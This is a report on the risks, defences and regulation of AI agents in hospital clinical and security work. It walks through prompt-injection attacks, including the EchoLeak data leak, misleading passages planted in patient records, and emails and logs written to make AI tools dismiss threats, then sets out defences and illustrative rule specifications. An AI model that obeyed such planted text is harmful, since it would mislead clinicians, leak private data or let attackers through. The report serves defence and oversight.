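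Untrusted text is often true, and agents need it. If a patient writes that they have stopped taking apixaban, the agent should take that into account. If the same message tells the agent to approve an early refill, the agent should treat this as a request, not an order. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the difference as one of authority: whoever writes a web page decides what it contains, but has no right to redefine the task of an agent that reads it.

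Language models do not reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from outside material. Many applications combine the two in a single text, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that no reliable marker shows where one ends and the other begins. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing text in the material a model reads in order to change what the model does. Such attacks differ from the unsafe requests in the Mount Sinai study, which came from staff who were entitled to instruct the agent.

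Security agents are especially exposed to untrusted text because attackers write some of what these agents read. A log records what an intruder sent, so it can contain text meant for the agent. Attacks through patient charts are probably rarer, because the attacker needs access to the chart, or to something that feeds into it, and a reason to change that patient's treatment.

Attackers are already trying prompt injection on security tools. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection their company, an email security vendor, has been seeing aims to make AI tools judge a malicious email harmless. A source told IT Brew about a few dozen such emails in one week but had not seen the tactic work. That is mildly reassuring, but a successful attack could go unnoticed because the alert would be closed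 and nobody would have a reason to reopen it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. According to Willison (2025), researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 about a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak. It let an outsider send an email that could make Copilot disclose private information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft announced the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers and that customers did not need to act.

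The GCVE (2025) vulnerability record for EchoLeak lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft assumed that the damage could spread beyond Copilot. Three days after the announcement, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a widely used product had the weakness, but not that anybody lost data.

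The researchers got past Copilot's existing filters against prompt injection. During the five months between the report and the announcement, customers could only have limited what Copilot could read, because they had no way to fix the flaw themselves. A low autonomy level would not have protected them either, because an assistant that only finds and summarises information (A0) can still leak it.

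### One misleading passage in a patient's record

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested two research systems in which several AI agents discuss a patient and agree on a decision. They added one passage to each record to steer the system towards a particular wrong answer. On medical exam questions, the added passage changed 26.8% of the correct decisions of one system, MDAgents, when it ran on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and 60.9% when it ran on the older Llama-3.3-70B.

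Discussion between the agents gave little protection. The passage changed 28.7% of correct decisions when Qwen worked alone and 52.2% when Llama worked alone. Compared with a single agent, the team did slightly better with one model and worse with the other. Every agent in the team reads the same record, so one passage can mislead most of them at once. Adding a second agent to check the first would gain a hospital little if both read the same misleading note.

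The models usually had the medical knowledge to reject the passage. When the researchers asked a misled model to check the passage against the patient's findings, it rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. The percentages do not predict how often a hospital's agent would go wrong, because exam questions are much shorter and tidier than real charts, and Sakib and colleagues did not study how an attacker would get text into a record.

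### Separating reading from acting

Sakib and colleagues turned the separate check into a defence. One model sorts the record's sentences into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgement supports the system's decision, another model checks all the judgements against the findings alone. The software removes any that fail, and the system decides again.

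On the exam questions, the defence reduced the success rate of attacks to between 4% and 7%, at a cost of about $2 per 1,000 records. Attackers who rewrote their text after seeing each answer still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. The defence also does not check whether the findings are true, so it cannot detect a false laboratory value.

The larger cost is the loss of true information. To measure this, the researchers added notes that supported the correct answer:

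| Share of correct answers | No added note | True note | True note, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard exam questions | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Hardest questions | 37% | 83% | 52% |

The defence removed more than half of the benefit of a true note in both rows. The loss is greatest on hard questions, where the model cannot confirm the note from its own knowledge. Those are also the cases where a specialist's letter is most useful. If a haematologist advises against apixaban for a reason that the findings do not show, the software may delete the advice. Showing the clinician any judgement that fails the check would be safer than removing it silently.

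A stricter design uses separate components for reading and acting. The first reads the outside text but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the date and result of the latest kidney test. The second sees the form but never the text. A field that accepts only a date cannot hold an order hidden in a letter, but the form also leaves out useful remarks that its designer did not anticipate.

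The reader can still put a false value in a valid field. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested simple defences on security logs with one small, older model. The defences, which included labelling text as untrusted and restricting the model to fixed answers, reduced the average success rate of attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%.

### Narrow permissions

Willison argues that EchoLeak-style data theft requires a system to have access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. A clinical agent needs both patient data and outside notes to do its job, so the practical choice is to restrict where it can send information.

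Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes how a health technology company is doing this for nine agents. Maiti is the company's head of security, so this is not an independent assessment. The design has four layers:

- **Isolation:** each agent runs in a sealed environment, so a misled agent cannot reach other agents' files. This adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is negligible beside the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that the model takes to answer. Reading files takes 20% to 40% longer.
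- **Hidden passwords:** a separate program holds the passwords and access keys and makes connections on the agent's behalf. The company had found 12 keys in one agent's settings file, where a misled agent could have revealed them.
- **Approved destinations:** the network blocks any connection to an address that is not on the agent's list. Staff have to update the list when addresses change and handle requests for exceptions.
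- **Labels:** the software marks outside text as untrusted and tells the model not to obey it.

Maiti considers the labels the weakest of the four layers because they work only if the model follows the instruction to respect them, while the other three do not depend on the model following instructions. In March 2026, however, the company was still moving to the full design. The agents' existing machines had neither the sealed environments nor the lists of approved destinations, so there is better evidence for the reported delays than for the protection.

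Limiting an agent's permissions does little to prevent harm from actions its job requires. Microsoft's phishing agent has to be able to close alerts, which is what the attackers in Scholten and Filar's emails want it to do.

### Fixed rules and the power to close alerts

The next defence is a fixed rule, in ordinary software outside the model, that decides which alerts the model may close. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this defence in a simulation of a large company's network. A language model sorting alerts alone removed 90% of the false alarms, but it also discarded 31% to 44% of the attacks. It discarded more when attackers had written misleading text into the logs.

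Canale first let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and other software had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. This recovered about a third of the lost attacks. The confidence requirement is the weaker of the two conditions because text that changes the model's verdict can also change its confidence. The final design sent every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more to analysts, bypassing the model.

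In that design, 80% of the detected attacks reached an analyst regardless of what the model concluded. The model discarded none of the 25 attacks left for it to decide. An attacker who adapted to the model's answers tried to hide 7 attacks and failed each time. These small numbers are weak evidence, because zero successes in 7 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%. When Canale repeated the test on three new simulated networks, the model discarded four attacks.

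Analysts had a modest 5.8 false alarms a day to read, but the whole system caught only 61% of attacks, and only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it. The rule helps only with attacks that the detection software has scored as risky, so it can't recover the ones the software misses.

### Confirmation and logs

A person can confirm each irreversible action before it takes effect, as at A2, though this takes up their time. Sending information outside the organisation is also irreversible, although it is easy to mistake for harmless reading. The person should see facts taken directly from the original system, because text that misled the agent can also affect the summary it shows.

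The organisation also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent whose larger payments go through only if the customer confirms within 60 seconds. Refusing by default is safe for a payment, but refusing a containment action leaves an attacker in the network.

Logs that the agent cannot alter let investigators find out what it read and did, though they do not prevent attacks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident records at every stage of an agent's work, from reading to acting. In a hospital, these records will contain patient information, so they need protection too. They also preserve the attacker's text, so an AI system that reviews them later is exposed to it.

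Maiti's company uses an AI agent to check the other agents' settings, and records that agent's actions in a log it cannot change or delete. The checking agent has access to all nine machines, so an attacker would gain the most by misleading it. Maiti suggests splitting the job so that the component that looks for problems cannot also change the machines.

### A dosing specification, rule by rule

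Kumar and Jha also give an illustrative specification, or set of fixed rules, for an agent that answers clinicians' questions about a chart and suggests doses. The rules have to hold even if notes in the chart contain text meant to make the agent suggest a wrong dose or reveal another patient's information. A separate program would check each of the agent's actions before it took effect. Nobody has tested the specification.

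| Rule | How software could enforce it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Every dosing recommendation cites an approved pharmacology source | Look up the citation in a collection the hospital has approved | A genuine source that does not support the dose |
| Nothing from one patient's record appears in a session about another | Let the agent open only the record that the clinician has selected | A result that someone filed in the wrong chart |
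| A recommendation that conflicts with the patient's allergies or current medicines goes no further | Compare the drug with coded lists of both | An allergy that appears only in a written note |

Suppose a note in the chart causes the agent to recommend a drug the patient is allergic to. The checking program, which does not read the note, finds the allergy in the coded list, blocks the recommendation and sends the case to a person as a high priority. No wording in the chart can change this, provided the agent cannot edit the allergy list. An agent with permission to tidy up the chart could remove the allergy entry, and its recommendation would then pass the check.

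Each rule also blocks some good care. An approved collection may lack a treatment for a rare disease. The right drug for a newborn can depend on an HIV test that is only in the mother's record, so the hospital needs a way for a clinician to open both records. Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs that interact and then monitor the patient closely, and a rule that blocks every interaction would send many of these cases to a queue. A better rule would block only the dangerous combinations and show a warning for the others.

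The specification also makes a clinical safety committee responsible for the rules, requires the medical director and the head of information security to approve changes, and requires the hospital to keep records for seven years. Each record identifies the version of the rules in force, so after an injury, investigators could tell whether the software had failed to apply a rule or the hospital had never written one.

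### A matching rule for a security agent

The following specification is an invented example for the agent that monitors the accountant's laptop, now used in a hospital. A real team would set its own numbers.

1. The agent may isolate only machines that the equipment list identifies as office laptops. It cannot edit the list.
2. It needs signals from two independent sensors. A statement in an email or log entry does not count as a signal.
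3. Isolating any other machine requires approval from an analyst who has signed in to the approval system. A message claiming that someone has approved the action has no effect.
4. It may isolate at most five laptops an hour, after which it must ask an analyst.
5. It may not close an alert that the detection software has scored as high risk.
6. A separate system records every request, including those it refuses, and the agent cannot change the record.

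The third rule addresses a failure that *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests for, in which a network-management agent takes an action because untrusted text appears to authorise it. Under the rule, even if such text leads the agent to request isolation of the medication server, the software will block the request.

At 02:10, the agent could still isolate the accountant's laptop within seconds if two sensors agreed. But it would have to wait for an analyst before responding to a real attack on a server or isolating a sixth infected laptop in the same hour. If wrongly isolating a laptop does 1 unit of harm, as in the earlier calculation, the agent's mistaken isolations can do at most 5 units of harm in an hour without an analyst's approval.

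These rules stop forbidden actions, but a permitted action can still be wrong, so all five of those laptops could be the wrong ones. The dosing specification has the same limit, since the agent that relied on the eight-month-old kidney test could pass all three checks and still recommend the wrong dose of apixaban. The hospital could add a rule that requires a recent test, as Utah has proposed for anticoagulant renewals, but that covers only one anticipated mistake. To find out how often the permitted actions are right, the hospital has to test the agent on realistic cases, including some with misleading text in the chart.

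## What regulators require of clinical and security agents

A hospital would adopt the rules in those two specifications by choice, but the law imposes others, and it treats the two kinds of agent very differently. Software that advises on treatment can be a medical device, in which case its maker must meet a regulator's conditions before selling it. Network defense software almost never counts as one, even if it can disconnect a hospital's medication server.

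### The four American tests

In 2016 the US Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, published a new interpretation of that exemption on 6 January 2026 and a slightly corrected text on 29 January. The interpretation, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), binds nobody, but the four tests it explains come from the statute. Software escapes device regulation only if it passes all four:

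1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result, a radiologist's report or a guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions, or recommends options, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

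The first test excludes many agents. Ferber and colleagues' oncology agent would fail it because it measured tumours on scans and classified tissue slides. Nolla's acne software in Utah would also fail, even while two physicians review each case, because FDA treats any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. On the fourth test, FDA considers a clinician making an urgent decision unlikely to have time to check the software's reasons. Software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm is therefore a device.

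Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the new text with the 2022 guidance it replaced. These are the main changes:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Device | FDA does not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a disease | Device | FDA does not enforce the rules in some cases |
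| Medical information | What clinicians normally discuss | Also other information whose relevance accepted sources support |
| Explanation of the algorithm | Detailed | A summary suited to the user |

The first two changes are enforcement discretion, meaning that the software is still legally a device but FDA chooses not to apply the rules. The agency can withdraw this discretion at any time, and its scope is narrow. A program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test qualifies, unless it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours.

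### Advice, a drafted order and an automatic renewal

The agent for atrial fibrillation from the first section would probably pass the tests as long as it only gives advice. FDA's examples include software that takes this diagnosis from a report and gives the clinician a prioritised list of treatments. To pass the fourth test, FDA recommends that the software identify its sources, summarise how its developers validated it and point out missing or unexpected data. An agent that concealed that the kidney test was eight months old would have a weak claim to the exemption. One that met the recommendations could be sold without FDA review.

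A drafted order is harder to classify. Device regulation does not cover standard order sets from which a clinician chooses. If the clinician picks apixaban from the agent's list and the agent fills in the form, the agent has arguably done little more than paperwork. If the agent presents a finished order for apixaban without offering a list, it has given a specific treatment output, which fails the third test. FDA would overlook this only if apixaban were the one appropriate drug, and many patients could take any of several anticoagulants. The National Law Review points out that FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate, and in practice the developer makes that judgement first.

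An automatic renewal fails the third test because no professional receives a recommendation. Under the guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients is a device. By that reading, Doctronic's software resembles decision support while a physician reviews each renewal beforehand, and becomes a device once the reviews happen afterwards. That change is also the boundary between A2 and A3. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the pilot depends on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

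The fourth test concerns what the software is *intended* to allow, so software can meet it without evidence that clinicians catch its mistakes. The software does not become a device if a clinician signs every order unread. FDA acknowledges automation bias and treats time pressure as a reason for more regulation, but its main remedy is information about sources and data. The CORA experiment gives some reason to doubt that remedy, since physicians resisted wrong advice less often when they thought a source supported it.

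### Arguments over the relaxation

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says critics of the 2022 guidance argued that it went beyond the statute and held back useful software. Their best example was the rule on lists, since padding a list with inferior options does not make patients safer. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports the complaint that the rule forced developers to build "artificial choice" into tools even when guidelines pointed to one treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger add that the old disclosure requirements were almost impossible to meet, and agree that FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of safety, because a risk score that reaches clinicians without review may not have been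 properly validated. They also consider it unusual that FDA made changes of this size without asking for public comment.

Goodman and Morgan (2026), who study clinical safety at the University of Maryland, welcome the prospect of easier access to care but object in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that research on safety has not kept up. They worry that an agent working alone must recognise its limits and call for help, which AI does much less well than answering medical questions. They compare the human supervisor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. They also worry about how an agent hands a case to a doctor. Nobody knows whether a short summary or a long list of possible diagnoses is safer, and independent researchers can find out only if companies share their data.

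The January guidance makes it easier for software that summarises a case and suggests a diagnosis to reach clinics, so the concern about hand-offs applies directly to it. The guidance is less relevant to the concern about agents working alone, because it still treats patient-facing agents as devices. For agents working alone, the problem is FDA's decision not to enforce the rules against the Utah pilots.

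Device review would not have supplied all the missing evidence either. Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that FDA had authorised by December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, and three had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission. Manufacturers bring most devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that 78% of the devices are for radiology, where studies usually measure accuracy. FDA clearance therefore shows that somebody checked the product's performance, but seldom that it improved patient outcomes.

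### Updates to an authorised device

The maker of an authorised device normally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For changes it can foresee, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will test them and what results it will accept. If FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

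The plan works well for changes such as retraining a chest X-ray program on more images. An agent can change in many more ways. Its maker may rewrite the instructions, add a tool or update the document collection, and another company may replace the underlying language model. The agent's performance can also drift without any change to the software, for example when a hospital starts recording kidney tests differently. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that current quality rules require new checks after release when the design changes, so gradual drift may not trigger any.

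Testing each version properly is also a lot of work. Suppose that an agent's recommendations are seriously wrong in 1% of cases, and its maker wants an 80% chance of noticing if an update doubles that to 2%. The formula from the Penda trial gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

cases for each version. Running both versions on the same cases would reduce the number, but clinicians would still have to grade the answers. If the maker used the same cases for every update, it might gradually tune the agent to the test.

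FDA set out these problems in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that neither changes policy nor proposes rules. The paper ranks software by the consequences of a wrong output and by whether the software informs, directs an action, acts under a professional's supervision or acts fully autonomously. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists prescribing a drug and starting an order set as examples of full autonomy. Makers would first test an agent on benchmarks, then confirm the results in a clinical setting, possibly by running it silently in a live workflow.

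Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for updates that range from a note in the device maker's own files to FDA's advance permission. Model developers could also give FDA confidential information about a model, which makers of devices built on that model could then cite. The device maker would remain responsible for testing the finished product, which it cannot do if the model changes without its knowledge. A contract that fixes the model version until the maker has tested the next one would solve much of this problem, but the maker would have to keep using a model with known faults while it tested the replacement.

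FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This makes sense for rare harms, which even a trial with thousands of patients can miss, but it protects patients only if the monitoring happens. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade for other devices.

Formal FDA rules for generative AI devices may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 and approved the first change plans from 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. The comment period on FDA's new paper closed on 19 October 2026.

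### Monitoring in hospitals and pressure to move faster

The FDA has begun to pay for some of the monitoring. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, an American non-profit that tests medical devices, announced a contract with the agency to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI (2026) said on 3 December that it would analyse 12 months of data from hospitals across the country, publish the results in an online tool and test some devices in its own laboratory. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If they start collecting data only then, the first full year will end in spring 2028.

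The project will at first cover few of the agents in this report. It concerns the more than 1,600 AI devices that FDA has authorised, and MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Agents that pass the four tests are outside the project's scope. The American Hospital Association asked FDA not to extend monitoring standards to such exempt decision support, because the work could distract hospitals from riskier products, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That is a reasonable concern for a small hospital, but the exclusion means that agents nobody reviewed before sale may also go untracked afterwards.

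ECRI's separate reporting network accepts reports about any AI tool used in patient care. When ECRI (2026) opened it to AI incidents in August, it also published a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety. About 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% did not know whether they had. Nine percent (about 11 people) reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to show how common such errors are.

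Schabacker also doubted how much protection a quick human review gives, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He wants hospitals to decide who has the authority to stop a tool before they introduce it. A clinician who can overrule the agent for one patient may not be able to switch it off for the whole ward, and who can turn it back on is a separate question.

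Meanwhile, much of the federal government is trying to get clinical AI into use sooner. Jewett, in *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns*, reports that the health department is putting money and support into agents that diagnose and prescribe, and that some officials consider the evidence inadequate. Besides ARPA-H's plan for a heart care agent, the efforts include:

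- a request for ideas on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care
- a proposed rule that would remove more than half of the certification requirements for health software, including some on decision support, according to ECRI's *AI Resources*
- an FDA pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, in which selected companies can offer certain digital devices before authorisation while they collect data on how patients fare

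The pilot could produce the evidence on patient outcomes that most authorised devices lack. The proposed rule, however, could reduce the information from certified software that hospitals use to judge tools that FDA does not review.

### The European Union

European law is stricter than US law about advice. Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally requires review by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. The atrial fibrillation agent would need this review even if a clinician could check every recommendation, whereas in the United States the clinician's ability to check can take the agent out of device regulation.

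In most cases, that classification also determines whether an AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's review. The Act also lists other high-risk uses, including sorting emergency patients by urgency. An agent that only takes notes would usually meet neither condition.

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, has to:

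- manage risks throughout the system's life and use suitable data
- write technical documentation and instructions for use
- make the system record events automatically
- design it so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and stop it
- achieve suitable accuracy and resist attacks, including inputs that someone has manipulated to mislead the model

The hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend its use if it appears dangerous and report serious incidents. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or builds its own, takes on the provider's duties. For example, a hospital that uses an agent platform such as Epic's may become the provider of a high-risk system if it gives a note-taking agent the job of recommending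 drugs.

The Act requires effective oversight, in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, by people who are aware of automation bias. It does not require a person to approve each case, so an A3 agent is possible in principle, though its provider would have to convince a notified body that the oversight works.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force by the end of July 2026, postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, and to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The European Parliament says the delay gives time to prepare the necessary standards. Until the duties apply, the device regulation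 is the main protection for patients.

The amendments moved machinery, but not medical devices, out of the part of the Act that applies in full. Makers of clinical agents will therefore have to satisfy both the Act and medical device law, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that product laws give relief only where the European Commission expressly provides for it. Systems on sale before the start date have a grace period, which ends when their design changes significantly. The Act does not settle whether a new language model counts as such a change, and if it does, few agents would keep the grace period for long.

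### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates clinical software under device rules from 2002, which let makers certify much standalone software themselves. The agency runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test difficult AI devices together, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules. National Health Service standards in England also require both the software's maker and the organisation using it to assess the risks to patients.

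### Official guidance for security agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents, written with the NSA and four allied agencies. The agencies tell organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. Their main instruction, quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, is to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

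This is good advice for a security team because it does not depend on predicting which mistake an agent will make. But the agencies cannot enforce it. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* describes the guidance as aimed at important government and infrastructure systems, and Forrester expects others to adopt it too. A private hospital that ignored it, however, would break no law. CISA can issue binding directives, such as an order to install a patch by a certain date, but only to federal civilian agencies.

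The US standards institute, NIST, is working on more detailed advice. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked the public how to protect agents from threats such as hijacking through untrusted text. The catalogue is voluntary for private companies but compulsory for federal agencies, so controls for agents could become compulsory in the federal government first. Contracts can also make voluntary standards binding. A hospital could require its security vendor to follow the joint guidance, and sue if the vendor did not.

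### Does only the clinical agent need permission?

A security agent usually needs no regulator's permission before sale, but the same is true of some clinical agents:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks drugs for a clinician to consider | No, if it passes the four tests | Yes, normally |
| Drafts an order for one drug | Unclear, unless only one drug is appropriate | Yes, if the agent recommends the drug |
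| Renews prescriptions by itself | Yes, though FDA has not enforced this in Utah | Yes |
| Isolates hospital computers | No | Not at present |

The last row follows because both systems define a medical device by its intended purpose. A security agent is meant to stop attackers, so it is not a medical device, even if it can disconnect machines that patients depend on. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers safety components of some critical infrastructure, but its recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity. CrowdStrike's faulty update, which disrupted 759 American hospitals, had not needed a health regulator's approval.

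Other laws regulate the hospital instead. American rules on health data require hospitals to assess security risks, control access and plan for emergencies. A vendor whose agent handles patient data for a hospital must also protect that data. In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires most larger health care providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents. These laws don't require anyone to test an agent before it is used, though a hospital may have to justify its choice of agent after something goes wrong.

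The contrast is weakest where a security agent works inside a medical device. Since 2023, makers of connected devices have had to show FDA how they will find and fix security flaws. If a manufacturer builds an agent into an infusion pump, FDA reviews it as part of the pump, but an agent on the hospital's network that can cut off the same pump gets no such review. It is less clear how FDA would treat a hospital or security company that writes its own patch for the pump, because anyone who makes a change that significantly affects a device's safety can count as a manufacturer. Tools from the UPGRADE programme could raise this question.

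The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is also due to narrow the gap. It sets security requirements for digital products, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Firewalls and systems that detect or block intrusions will generally need an outside assessment before sale, and so would an agent built into one. The assessment will cover the product's own security, but it won't measure how often the agent isolates the wrong machine, which a ward needs to know.

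### Who is liable

An American patient injured by a wrong prescription can usually sue the clinician, and often the hospital, for negligence. The court asks what a reasonably careful clinician would have done. At A1 and A2 a clinician decides, so the software's recommendation is a poor defence for an obvious mistake. It is less clear whether a clinician would be liable for rejecting good advice, as officers at Penda often did. As agents improve, a patient's lawyer may argue that a careful clinician would have followed the agent, and could use the agent's log to prove that the warning appeared.

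At A3 no clinician has judged the case, so responsibility shifts towards the hospital that allowed the arrangement and the company that made the agent. American courts have not settled whether software is a product under the strict liability rules for defective goods, so a patient suing the company may have to prove that it was careless. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that FDA's most demanding form of approval can also block many claims under state law. The ordinary clearance that most AI devices receive generally does not block them, and the maker of an unregulated agent has no such protection either.

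A new EU product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker broke mandatory safety rules, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The maker remains responsible for updates under its control. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI, so negligence claims against a doctor or hospital still depend on each country's law.

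For security agents, the first dispute is usually between the customer and the vendor, and it is largely decided by their contract, which commonly caps the vendor's liability. After the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, Delta Air Lines claimed losses of about $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited any liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue claims that included gross negligence, which might get around such a cap. A hospital has less bargaining power than an airline and should read the liability clause before it lets an agent isolate anything.

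A patient harmed because an agent disconnected the medication server has no contract with the security vendor, so they would probably sue the hospital. The hospital would have to explain why it let the agent act on that server and how the ward was supposed to work without the server. The new European directive could also let the patient claim against the software's maker for the injury, though it would not let the hospital claim for lost income. If an attack spreads because the agent closed an alert, the patient would have to show that a competent team would have stopped the attack in time.

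In both sectors, the hardest liability cases will involve several companies. In a hospital, for example, one company may have supplied the model, another the agent and a third the records system, while the hospital chose the agent's permissions. If untrusted text in a chart led to the wrong dose, each could blame one of the others or whoever wrote the text. To decide who was responsible, a court would need logs of what the agent read, which version was running and who had approved its permissions.

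## Building a safety case for each kind of agent

A safety case is an organisation's written reasons for letting an agent act, set down before the agent starts work so that other people can check them. Without one, a court investigating an injury would have to reconstruct those reasons afterwards. A safety case consists of a claim that the agent is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

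The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. For example, a clean record in the first phase of a Utah pilot could be used as evidence for the claim that "the AI can renew prescriptions safely without a physician's approval." The safety case would also need an argument for why results obtained with a physician would still hold without one.

### Where the method comes from

Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people and no regulator can write a rule for every plant. British nuclear sites were among the first to use them. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that each operator explain to the regulator how it controlled the dangers on its installation, and Britain made this a legal duty in 1992. Railways, military aviation and England's National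 Health Service also use safety cases.

The main objection to safety cases is that people who set out to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this argument for years. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. They missed their best chance to find the design flaws behind the fire. A vendor whose agent has run for a year without a known injury could easily make the same mistake.

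The usual remedy for confirmation bias in a safety case is for its writers to include the strongest reasons for doubt, let somebody else look for more, and state in advance what observation would defeat the claim. Leveson would go further and have analysts try to show that the system is *unsafe*. These remedies depend on the challenger doing the job properly. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and the review found that the adviser had not done so. But an organisation without a safety case still has to decide whether to let the agent act, and its staff will have the same bias and give outsiders less to challenge. There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

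### Proposals for clinical agents

Liu and Liu, who proposed the A0 to A4 scale, adapt the method in two documents. The *automation scope of practice* records what an agent may do and under what conditions, much as a scope of practice does for a nurse or pharmacist. The *autonomy safety case* links that authority to evidence from where the agent works and lists the remaining risks. If a supporting condition fails, the hospital withholds the action, lowers the agent's level or suspends it. For example, an agent might withhold one renewal because a kidney test is missing, and drop to A2 for every patient if the link to the laboratory fails.

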